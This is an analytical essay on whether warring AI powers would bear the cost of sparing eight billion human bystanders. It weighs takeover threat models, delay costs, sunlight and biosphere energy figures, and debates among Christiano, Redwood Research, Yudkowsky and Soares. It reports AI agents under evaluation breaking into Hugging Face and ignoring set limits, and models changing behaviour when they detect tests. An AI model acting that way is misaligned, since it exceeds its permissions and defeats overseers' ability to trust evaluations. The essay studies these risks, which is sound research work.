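# Whether AI Combatants Would Bear the Cost of Sparing Human Bystanders

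## The scenario, the parties and the terms

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether AI systems could seize power from people, and what would happen to humanity if they did. But if several powerful AI systems exist at once, they, or groups built around them, might fight one another. Most people would then have no part in the war but would live where it took place. Their survival would depend on how much the fighting powers would have to give up to spare them, and on whether those powers had any reason to do so.

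Suppose that two AI powers of roughly equal strength are at war over Earth and the rest of the solar system. Each runs its own mines, power stations, factories and weapons, and can build more without human labour. Eight billion people do not work or fight for either power and make nothing that either needs, but they occupy land, drink water and depend on a climate that the two powers' war industries could ruin. The question is how much either power would give up to keep them alive.

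An AI combatant is an AI system, or a faction in which AI systems do most of the fighting and planning, that is at war with a comparable power. A bystander is a human who takes no part in the war and belongs to neither side's forces. Sparing means accepting some disadvantage so that bystanders survive.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine several ways a situation like this could arise, each ending with all or nearly all humans dead. In one, states hand their armies over to fleets of drones and program "red lines" into them. A single border violation sets off a counterattack that crosses a deeper line, and the machines keep fighting while their countries' populations die out. In another, there is no war, but covering farmland with solar panels and machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food in one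 region after another, and most people starve. In a third, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. These are possibilities to avoid, not forecasts. They show that bystanders can die under fire, through the loss of land and food to industry, or because somebody uses their lives as leverage. A war between AI powers could involve all three.

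The scenario also assumes that neither side can win quickly, which not everyone accepts. Nate Soares, whose essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for humanity would destroy it, does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage easily enough to keep them short. If he is right, what the victor does matters far more than how the war is fought. There are reasons to expect a closer contest, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think that espionage would soon erase any lead one state gained over another.

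### Human-aligned and indifferent factions

A human-aligned faction is one whose AI systems give human life substantial weight among their goals. "Substantial" has no agreed threshold, but Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which tries to estimate how many people would die if AI systems seized power, treats a weight above one part in a thousand as large.

Researchers often use "aligned" in another sense, for an AI system that pursues the goals its developers intended. Such a system could still not care whether bystanders live. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If such a leader cared nothing for people abroad, a perfectly obedient system would amount to a faction indifferent to them.

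An indifferent faction is one whose AI systems give human life no weight, or almost none, for or against. The difference matters because AIs that give human life even a tiny positive weight may spare people where doing so requires little sacrifice, while AIs that give it none would, without an outside incentive, sacrifice nothing to spare them. The definition excludes factions that actively want people dead. Redwood Research considers such a wish unlikely, though not negligible, and puts the chance that it leads to human extinction after an AI takeover at perhaps 4%.

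These two kinds of faction can be paired in three ways. When both are human-aligned, they would prefer to spare bystanders and are fighting over something else, such as who should govern or whose wishes should count. Their shared preference gives them a basis for limiting the war, but each still has to worry that its own restraint will give the other an advantage.

A human-aligned faction is in a harder position when its enemy is indifferent to people, because it alone accepts the disadvantages of restraint. The enemy can also exploit its concern for people, for example by placing weapons where any strike on them would kill a great many bystanders.

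When both factions are indifferent, neither wants the bystanders alive for their own sake. The bystanders would have to hope that nobody gained from killing them, that they had some leverage, or that the two sides settled on a mutual limit for reasons unrelated to human welfare.

### A habitable Earth, shelters and uploads

"Humanity survives" can describe very different outcomes, some of which require a faction to give up more than others. The most demanding is a habitable Earth, with people still living more or less where they live now. A faction that wants this has to limit its industry's effects on the whole planet, because waste heat, pollution and the loss of farmland and sunlight all threaten Earth's habitability.

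Keeping people in shelters takes fewer resources. A shelter here is a sealed habitat with its own air, food and cooling, which leaves the faction free to do as it likes with the world outside. Redwood Research suggests that an AI with only an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the remaining people lived on in shelters.

Preserving people as uploads would take the fewest resources of any option. An upload is a person's mind, copied from the brain and run on a computer. Nobody can make one today. If it became possible, an upload would need hardware and electricity but no farmland or breathable air. Redwood Research guesses that keeping humanity in this form might take about a trillionth of the eventual resources of a power at peace, compared with less than a billionth for preserving Earth.

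Many people would not regard being uploaded as a way of staying alive. Philosophers disagree about it, and the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of the profession, included the question of whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is "survival or death" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) discusses the same problem. A common objection is that uploading could result in two separate minds, because a scan might leave the original person alive or a computer might run two uploads from one scan, and it is hard to see how both minds could be the one person who was scanned. Those who think that uploading preserves a person reply that memories, character and intentions make someone who they are, so a mind with all of these is still that person, whatever it runs on.

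Redwood Research counts an upload as a death only if the person would object, on reflection, to being uploaded or to what happens to them after the scan. Soares has a stricter standard for survival. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he would still say it had killed us if it built an improved facsimile of humanity. The disagreement matters more in wartime, because a faction that scanned eight billion people in a hurry would probably not ask for each person's consent.

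### Distinction and proportionality

States have written rules on how much a party at war must give up to protect people outside the fighting. Two of them, distinction and proportionality, come up often in arguments about restraint. Their main treaty text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977* to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture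 or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that supplies a weapons factory could meet this definition even if it also heats a city. Proportionality then limits the harm an attacker may do to the city's inhabitants. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no numerical limit, and the harm it permits grows with the anticipated military advantage.

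The rules leave a large gap when applied to AI combatants. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so covering the world's farmland with solar panels is not an attack. Articles 35 and 55 forbid methods of warfare likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, but it is doubtful that building up a war economy counts as a method of warfare. An AI faction could therefore choose every target lawfully and still starve the bystanders through its industry.

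The legal term "civilian" also covers more people than "bystander" does. Article 50 defines civilians as people outside the armed forces and a few related groups, so a worker in an arms factory is a civilian. The eight billion people in the scenario do not give either side even that much help.

### The argument from cheapness and the argument from war

Both arguments depend on two quantities. The price of sparing is the fraction of its expected gains that a faction gives up by sparing bystanders. Slack is whatever a faction can devote to other aims without noticeably lowering its chance of survival or victory.

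Redwood Research argues, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano did in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, that sparing humanity would take only a minute share of what an AI power would eventually own. Even a faint motive would therefore be enough, and it could come from the AI's own preferences or from other powerful beings that care about humans and offer something in return. Redwood and Christiano conclude that an AI power would quite probably let people live, much as human societies spend small sums on preserving things that few of their members think about.

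According to the argument from war, a faction fighting an equal loses the slack it would need to spare humans. A few days' delay that would barely affect a power at peace could make a power at war lose most of what it is fighting for. Even factions that would have spared people in peacetime might then stop doing so. Christiano himself considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

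### The available evidence

Nobody has observed a war between AI powers, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it consists of physical estimates, such as how much energy the biosphere holds or how long keeping Earth livable would delay an expanding industry. The energy figures are based on measurement, but the delay estimates are largely informed guesswork. Redwood Research describes its own notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative.

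Another part comes from game theory, which works out what a purely self-interested power would do under stated conditions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity, and then weakens humanity's position step by step. The AI cooperates while humans can credibly punish misbehaviour. If humans cannot punish it but can move from one AI's territory to a rival's, each AI restrains itself to avoid losing them. If people are trapped with a single very strong AI, they still avoid catastrophe provided that it is patient enough, because it takes some of what they produce and would have less to take if it ruined them. This last reason for restraint would not protect bystanders in the scenario who produce nothing that either combatant wants, though the possibility of punishment or escape might still help them.

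History offers many real cases, including the treatment of civilians, neutral states and wildlife in past wars. But people fought those wars, and human armies need human soldiers, workers and taxpayers. A general who destroys a population destroys something that one side or the other could have used. An AI combatant with automated factories doesn't have this reason to hold back. In this respect at least, wildlife is a closer parallel than civilians, despite their other differences.

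Researchers can also place current AI models in invented conflicts and record what they choose. Unlike historical cases, these tests examine actual AI systems. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A model may therefore spare civilians in a test because it infers that its examiners want it to.

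The scenario lies beyond present systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (June 2026) notes reports that lethal autonomous weapons have been used in Libya and Ukraine. It says AI plays a growing part in how wars are fought, but finds no evidence so far that AI systems have driven humanity into a war.

A month later, in July, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was putting the agents through a cybersecurity evaluation, and no human had told them to attack the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, though they describe superintelligent AI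 as, for now, "only a theoretical possibility". The July agents acted together and ignored the limits people had set, but they ran on computers that people owned and powered. They had no mines, factories or territory, and no rival of equal strength to fight.

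## What sparing humanity would cost a power at peace

Suppose an AI power controls Earth and has no rival. Nobody will seize its factories if it builds them a little more slowly, so it can weigh keeping eight billion people alive as it would any other use of its resources. The argument that sparing humanity would take few resources starts from this case.

In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing humans. Nearly all of that gain would come from speed, because a power that wanted to keep Earth livable would have to slow its industry for a while. Christiano thought the delay would be more like a month than a year. Redwood Research similarly expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's industry by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and it too treats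 the delay as the main loss.

Neither of them explains how a month's delay turns into a fraction of a billionth. The calculation is short and uses only the sunlight Earth would go on using and the time the power would lose.

### The sunlight

A power that wanted all of the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over an imaginary sphere whose radius is the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth. Earth blocks only a disc of its own radius *r*. The share it blocks is therefore

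π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *r*² ÷ 4*d*²

With *r* at 6.37 million metres and *d* at 149.6 billion metres, the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which gives nearly the same share.

People could survive on far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing food and cooling shelters would take more energy, but even a thousand times as much would be two parts in a trillion.

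If the power intends to spread beyond the solar system, Earth's sunlight is a negligible part of the energy it could use. Ord estimates that a civilisation starting from here could command at most about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight. The sunlight reaching Earth is 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. The power could leave humanity the entire Sun permanently and give up only one part in 10²⁰.

### The delay

Lost time costs more, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Distant galaxies are receding from ours, and beyond a certain distance nothing that left today could ever catch up with them, even at the speed of light. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies. On a scale that leaves out the stretching of space, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's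 volume varies with the cube of its radius, so the volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies. A power that starts expanding a year late arrives everywhere a year late and never reaches those galaxies. For any short delay, the fraction lost is the delay in years divided by five billion.

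| Time lost | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Who expects a delay or price of this size |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 44 trillion | People who think AI industry would grow explosively, according to Christiano |
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | The same people |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | Redwood Research, as a probable upper limit for keeping people alive |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | Redwood Research, as a very likely upper limit |
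| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | Christiano, as the top of his range of prices |

Redwood's claim that the loss would be well under a billionth is therefore correct if its guess about the delay is correct. Christiano's range covers delays from less than two days to five years.

The delay also depends on what the power chooses to preserve. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, described the shelter option when discussing the notes. The power would expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then pause as needed while it moved people inside. He thought the pause would probably last under a month. Leaving Earth undamaged and doing more of the building in space would cause a longer delay, by his guess under three years and probably under one. Even with a three-year delay, this most demanding form of sparing would lose the power only one part in 1.7 billion.

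Redwood's figure of a trillionth for uploads looks less secure, because it corresponds to a delay of less than two days. That is very little time to find and scan eight billion people, unless industry can keep growing around them during the scanning. Greenblatt himself said in the discussion that the delays for scanning and sheltering seemed comparable. He thought shelters might take up to a thousand times as many resources as uploads, or no more at all. A power that cared only slightly about people might then have little reason to scan them instead of housing them.

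### How far the estimate can be trusted

The astronomy is the more certain half of the calculation. Astronomers often express a galaxy's distance by its redshift, the amount by which the expansion of space has stretched its light. Ord places the limit of reach at a redshift of 1.8, as does the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). *A Map of the Universe* places it at 1.69, which corresponds to a radius of about 15.5 billion light years. Either figure gives a yearly loss of about one part in five billion. The speed of travel also makes little difference. Ord finds almost the same proportional losses for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, because a slower fleet can reach a smaller sphere, but that sphere also shrinks more slowly.

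All of these figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of cosmology, and that his limits might not apply if a model without acceleration replaced it.

A late starter loses starlight as well as receding galaxies, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an earlier attempt to estimate the cost of delay, counts this waste and calls the loss from a century's postponement "astonishing by any standard". As a proportion, it is small. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year of uncollected light is one ten-billionth of its lifetime output. Adding that to the lost galaxies would bring the total loss from a year's delay to about three parts in ten billion.

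Even a power that never left the solar system, let alone colonised other galaxies, would give up a similarly small share of its resources by sparing humanity. The Sun has roughly five billion years of steady burning left, so a month's delay would lose one sixty-billionth of that time. Leaving Earth its sunlight would use a larger share, one part in 2.2 billion, but the two together would still be less than a billionth.

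The length of the delay is much less certain than the astronomy. It depends on how quickly an automated industry could grow, how much heat and pollution it would release, and how soon it could move into space. Christiano and Redwood are guessing about all of these. But even if the delay were a hundred times longer than Redwood's estimate of a month, the loss would still be less than two parts in a billion.

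Living humans might also endanger the power by sabotaging its machines or trying to build an AI to oppose it. Soares asks in his essay why an AI would leave such clever antagonists behind it. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the exchange suggested that the power could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, since running them would take little energy compared with feeding the humans.

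This answer is plausible for a power with overwhelming superiority, but it deserves more attention than it usually gets. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything reduces a power's expected gains by a billionth, which is sixty times what it would lose from a month's delay. Christiano was talking about inconvenience, which is much milder than ruin, and he gave a billionth only as an upper limit. Still, even a very slight human threat to the power's survival would reduce its expected gains by more than the galaxies it lost by waiting.

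### Arnault's 77 dollars

A power might not make even so small a sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, illustrated this in 2024 with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who then had about $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's output equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, but Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

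Yudkowsky argued that a power which leaves a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth ends up with slightly less of everything it wants, so it will close the gap unless it has some reason to want people alive. He was answering people who thought that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Trade would not help either if the power could use the same sunlight to make more of anything people could sell. If the power did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a small part of the light that falls on Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive.

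Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault as a claim about indifferent AIs, and he insisted that he meant it narrowly. It leaves open what happens when an AI cares a little about humans. Several readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Anyone who predicted that he would give something to people in need would have been right, even though he has given nothing to most of them.

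Another reader objected that Arnault refuses individual strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, more than three times what he had. Humanity would be making only one request, for a single planet. The reader also thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

The reply to this was that humans have no special claim either. A power that spared them might have to consider every other species and every earlier AI that asked for the same treatment. The strength of this reply depends on the number of claimants. If each request took resources equivalent to a month's delay, a power could grant about 600 million of them before using 1% of what it had. Even a generous count of species, earlier AIs and alien civilisations might fit within that. Yudkowsky was counting everything on which a power could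 conceivably spend $77, which is a far larger number. Arnault could pay for only about two billion of those things, so if he chose at random he would almost certainly miss any particular one. But nobody is asking for most of those purchases, whereas humans already exist and are part of the power's own history. An AI that gave some weight to those already there would be choosing from a much shorter list.

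### Apples and peaches

A commenter on Redwood's notes raised a sharper objection, that an AI that cares slightly about humans will not necessarily spend slightly on them. Suppose a shopper values peaches at $5 each and apples at five cents. The shopper prefers an apple to nothing, but if peaches are always available and cost the same as apples, the shopper will spend the whole grocery budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still always prefer to use the resources for something else.

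The objection depends on how the power values additional resources. A power might value every galaxy equally, however many it already has. At three galaxies a year, it loses a quarter of a galaxy by waiting a month, or some 25 billion stars if the galaxy resembles the Milky Way. It will spare people only if it values their survival more than whatever it could do with those stars. Its 20 billion other galaxies make no difference to this comparison.

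A second kind of power might value every doubling of its resources equally, so that its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it has. Losing a small fraction *p* of its resources reduces its satisfaction by ln(1 ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is almost exactly *p* when *p* is small. The loss therefore depends only on the fraction, however much the power has. This power will accept a month's delay if it values human survival at least a forty-billionth as much as doubling its resources. A weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough to save them under these values but not under the first set.

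A year's delay loses three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second, but Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that it is the relative loss "that matters". He says waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the quality of what humanity achieved in each galaxy by just one part in five billion. His calculation also works for a power that values every galaxy equally, because an improvement spread over 20 billion galaxies can outweigh the loss of three. Sparing humans brings no such improvement, so such a power would have to want them alive enough to give up a definite number of stars.

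Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He used "a small motive" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and he would not count a preference as "caring" in this sense if the value of a single galaxy could outweigh it. He pointed out that people often act on motives that are not about the final arrangement of matter. Even someone fairly utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt accepted that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to make an exception for humans.

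That reply answers the charge of a logical error, but it also shows that a "small" motive can involve a very large sacrifice. Giving up 25 billion stars for eight billion people would take only a tiny share of the power's wealth, but it is far more than any human has ever given up. The commenter thought that people, and groups that have to satisfy several factions, naturally set aside a fixed share, but that this was a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Greenblatt thought the motive was fairly natural, though not guaranteed. Nobody has yet tested this on a system with comparable wealth, and which of them is right affects the outcome more than any plausible correction to the length of the delay.

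The commenter also raised a difficulty with choices that a power has to make repeatedly. An AI that picked a use for Earth in one quick decision might sometimes pick preservation, even if it slightly preferred something else. A long plan, however, gives it many chances to change its mind. If it had to reaffirm its choice a hundred times, with a 90% chance of keeping to it each time, it would complete the plan about once in 38,000 attempts. These figures are only an illustration, and an AI that made a binding decision early on would avoid the problem. But a shelter has to stay sealed and supplied for generations, so a passing inclination to build one would not be enough.

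### What human societies pay for

Christiano's best evidence that slight concerns receive resources is how human societies spend money. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on avoiding the deaths of others for whom they feel very little, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would cost humanity about $1,700 a year. If societies with many competing needs can afford hundreds of concerns at that level, Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would have none that protected people.

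However, Redwood Research concedes in its own notes that people and organisations almost never pursue priorities well when those priorities are extremely small, need few resources and differ from the rest of what they do. Someone has to notice the aim, work out what it requires and see that it gets done, and this can take more resources than the aim itself. A company might sincerely prefer that a rare beetle on a building site survive and still pour the concrete, because no one was responsible for protecting it.

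These two observations are compatible, because humanity leaves its $100 aims to the few people who care about them, rather than having eight billion people each contribute a tiny fraction of a cent. The people who care a great deal about the beetle give their own evenings and money to it, and everyone else tolerates them. A power of many AIs with varied aims and some freedom to act on them might work the same way, and one of its members might take up the humans' cause. A single AI with one ordered list of priorities would have no such enthusiast and would have to attend to the matter itself.

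An AI might manage this better than a human organisation would, because people have little attention to spare, while an AI directing the industry of a whole planet could assign a great many capable workers to a minor problem with little effect on its other work. Redwood Research makes a similar point, and thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it slightly wanted humans alive and never get around to acting on it. It puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that small motives would not be enough at around 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and suffices. The 20% has to cover inattention, impatience and competition between AIs. The commenter with the peaches disagreed, and thought small motives would fail by default unless something else in the AI's makeup gave them force.

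### Impatience

Everything so far assumes that the power values a galaxy it reaches in ten billion years as highly as one it could have tomorrow. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the percentage of its value that something loses for each year of waiting. For short delays, the share of value lost is roughly the discount rate multiplied by the length of the delay.

Even a modest discount rate makes the loss from delay far larger than the estimates suggest. At 1% a year, a month's delay loses about one part in 1,200 of the future's value to the AI, which is 50 million times the loss from galaxies that become unreachable. At 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human business, it loses about one part in 240. Redwood Research acknowledges the problem, and says that extremely small motives might not be enough if the AI would lose much more than a millionth from a month's delay.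 A discount rate of a little over a thousandth of one percent a year is enough to make the loss a millionth. The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity therefore requires the AI either to be extraordinarily patient or to give people far more than a billionth of its concern.

Risk can give even a patient power a reason to hurry. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) set off a debate in which one participant objected that an asteroid might strike, or someone might build a hostile AI, during a year spent sparing Earth. Suppose that a power has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of losing everything until it has spread to other stars. A month's delay then adds about a one-in-1.2-million chance of losing everything, an expected loss 50,000 times larger than the loss of galaxies from the same delay. Ord's reasoning supports the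 same conclusion. If a one-in-five-billion improvement in the chance of success justifies a year's wait, then a year's wait that reduces that chance by more than one in five billion does more damage through risk than through lost galaxies.

A power could avoid some of this loss by sending its first ships to other stars before accepting the delay, so that a disaster at home would no longer wipe it out. How much this would reduce the loss depends on how much of Earth's industry it needed to launch the ships.

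Redwood replies that most versions of the impatience problem also make a takeover less likely. An AI that badly wants results soon has less to gain from a long struggle for control, and more reason to accept whatever people offer it in the meantime. This reduces the chance that a very impatient AI ever rules Earth, but it is less reassuring about a moderately impatient one. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would still keep about nine-tenths of the value of a prize that took ten years to win, which is reason enough to try for it. Once in power, it would lose 50 million times as much from a month's delay as the cosmological estimate suggests.

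## What Earth's surface and biosphere are worth to machine factions

For a machine faction, the main disadvantage of sparing human bystanders is slower industry on a single planet. How much that matters depends on what the faction wants from the planet's surface and whether it can get the same things elsewhere. Machines do not need breathable air or mild weather, and many would last longer without rain, salt and oxygen, but Earth still has much they could use.

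### What machines could use

An AI faction would start with the factories, power stations and data centres that people have already built. Data centres in the United States drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2023, according to figures that Turyshev (2026) cites in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study of computing in space. No other place in the solar system has a chip factory, a steelworks or a power grid. Even a faction that planned to leave Earth would have to build its first rockets and mining robots here.

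Earth also has unusually good ores. Ordinary rock contains only about 60 grams of copper per tonne, but over millions of years hot water in the crust has dissolved metals and deposited them in concentrated form. Copper miners typically dig rock with about a hundred times the ordinary concentration. Water has not circulated through the Moon in a comparable way, so a lunar mine would probably have to process far more rock for its copper. The mine would have plenty of iron, aluminium, silicon and titanium, but very little carbon or nitrogen. Some asteroids are rich in carbon, and others contain iron and nickel that are already metallic.

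A machine on Earth can easily pass its heat to air or water, and evaporating about 35 tonnes of water a day carries away a megawatt. A machine in a vacuum can only radiate its heat, which takes large panels. Turyshev calculates that a satellite with one megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives an industry figure of about half that. Estimates vary partly because a hotter panel radiates much more heat from the same area.

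Earth's surface is a poor place to collect sunlight, because night, clouds and air remove most of it.

| Place | Average sunlight on a square metre | Minimum energy to lift a kilogram free of the body's gravity | Materials and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | About 185 watts | 63 megajoules | Rich ores; air and water for cooling |
| Low Earth orbit | Up to 1,360 watts, nearly without a break in some orbits | 29 megajoules from an altitude of 500 km | No materials; radiators only |
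| Moon | 1,360 watts facing the Sun, with two-week nights in most places | 2.8 megajoules | Common metals, some polar ice; radiators |
| Mercury | About 9,100 watts facing the Sun, with 88-day nights | 9 megajoules | Common metals; radiators, in fierce heat by day |
| Main asteroid belt | About 190 watts facing the Sun | Almost none for small bodies | Metals, carbon and water; radiators |

No other place in the table has everything Earth has. A power could mine asteroids and put its solar collectors near Mercury, but it would first have to move equipment between the two places and build an industry that worked without air or water.

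### What gravity costs

Escaping Earth takes 22 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Moon. Putting a kilogram into orbit at 500 kilometres takes at least 34 megajoules, about a dollar's worth of electricity. But SpaceX, the largest launch company, charges roughly $3,400 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 flight, according to Turyshev's comparison. Nearly all of that pays for the rocket and its operation. A rocket has to lift its own propellant, which makes up about nine-tenths of its launch weight.

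More launches should bring the price down. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. If that continued, the price could drop below $200 by about 2035, but SpaceX would have to fly its much larger Starship rocket about 180 times a year. Reusing each part of the rocket a hundred times might bring the company's own costs down to $15 per kilogram or less.

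An AI power with automated rocket factories could perhaps get there sooner. It would also need to launch only enough machinery to start mining the Moon or an asteroid, and could then build the rest of its industry from what it found there. Launch sites on Earth matter most until the industry in space can grow without supplies from Earth.

### Computing in orbit in 2026

Companies have begun testing whether one part of this industry, computing, can work in space. Starcloud, a start-up, launched an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025 and trained a small model on it, as Scripps News reported in *Could AI data centers run in space?* Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips, with about the combined computing power of one ordinary server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

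By the end of the month, the satellite had answered its first prompt, as Beals (2026) announced in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. Engineers had asked it for a haiku about being in space. Google plans to test the chips under heat and radiation next, and to launch two linked satellites in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Google's Project Suncatcher satellite sends first AI response from space*.

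Tests on the ground suggest that radiation may be manageable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fired a proton beam at one of Google's chips and its host computer. The chip's memory began to malfunction at almost three times the dose expected over five years in orbit, and the other components withstood much more. Radiation still caused occasional silent errors in calculations. The researchers thought the error rate was probably acceptable for running a finished model but did not know how it would affect training.

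SpaceX plans a much larger network, called Starmind. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that competitors and astronomers objected, citing concerns about collisions and debris. According to Saxena, 16,910 satellites were in orbit when SpaceX applied in January, so the full network would be about 59 times as large. The licence requires the first satellite to be in orbit by November 2033 and the whole network by November 2040, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX expects to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News in *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

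Nobody has shown that such a network would make economic sense. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a claim by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, that a gigawatt of computing would require 10,000 tonnes of satellites. Launching them would cost $2 billion at the hoped-for price of $200 per kilogram. Turyshev's more detailed estimate is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes for a gigawatt. Launching that much would cost between $7 billion and $12 billion at the hoped-for price, and well over $100 billion at the current Falcon 9 price.

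An AI combatant would weigh orbit against the ground differently from a company. Part of the commercial case for putting data centres in orbit is that those on the ground face local opposition and wait years for power. Saxena reports that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026, and that two reactors at one Georgia power station took 15 years to build. A faction that had already seized the land would not need anyone's permission to build on it, so its reasons for choosing orbit would have to be sunlight, safety and room to expand.

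These satellites also depend on Earth. People make every chip, panel and radiator on the ground, and Google's design assumes that each satellite will last about five years. A faction that moved its computing into orbit but left its factories on Earth would still have to defend them.

### The energy in living matter

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI might burn the biosphere for fuel. It could get energy from both the Sun and living matter, so it would burn living matter whenever that yielded more energy than collecting it took.

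The total is easy to estimate. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo put the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, published in 2018. Carbon makes up roughly half the weight of dry plant matter, which releases about 19 gigajoules per tonne when burned. The biosphere therefore holds

(550 billion ÷ 0.5) tonnes × 19 billion joules per tonne ≈ 2.1 × 10²² joules

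Sunlight reaches Earth at 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.5 × 10²² joules a day. Burning all living matter would yield about as much energy as 1.4 days of that sunlight. A machine faction could use less than this, because some of the matter is in microbes deep underground, and fresh wood contains a lot of water that has to boil off.

Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Averaged over the whole planet, living matter contains 41 megajoules per square metre and the surface receives 16 megajoules of sunlight a day, so living matter holds about 2.6 days' worth of sunlight. His figure is about four times too high for Earth as a whole. It is much closer for land, where plants hold about seven days' worth, and too low for dense rainforest.

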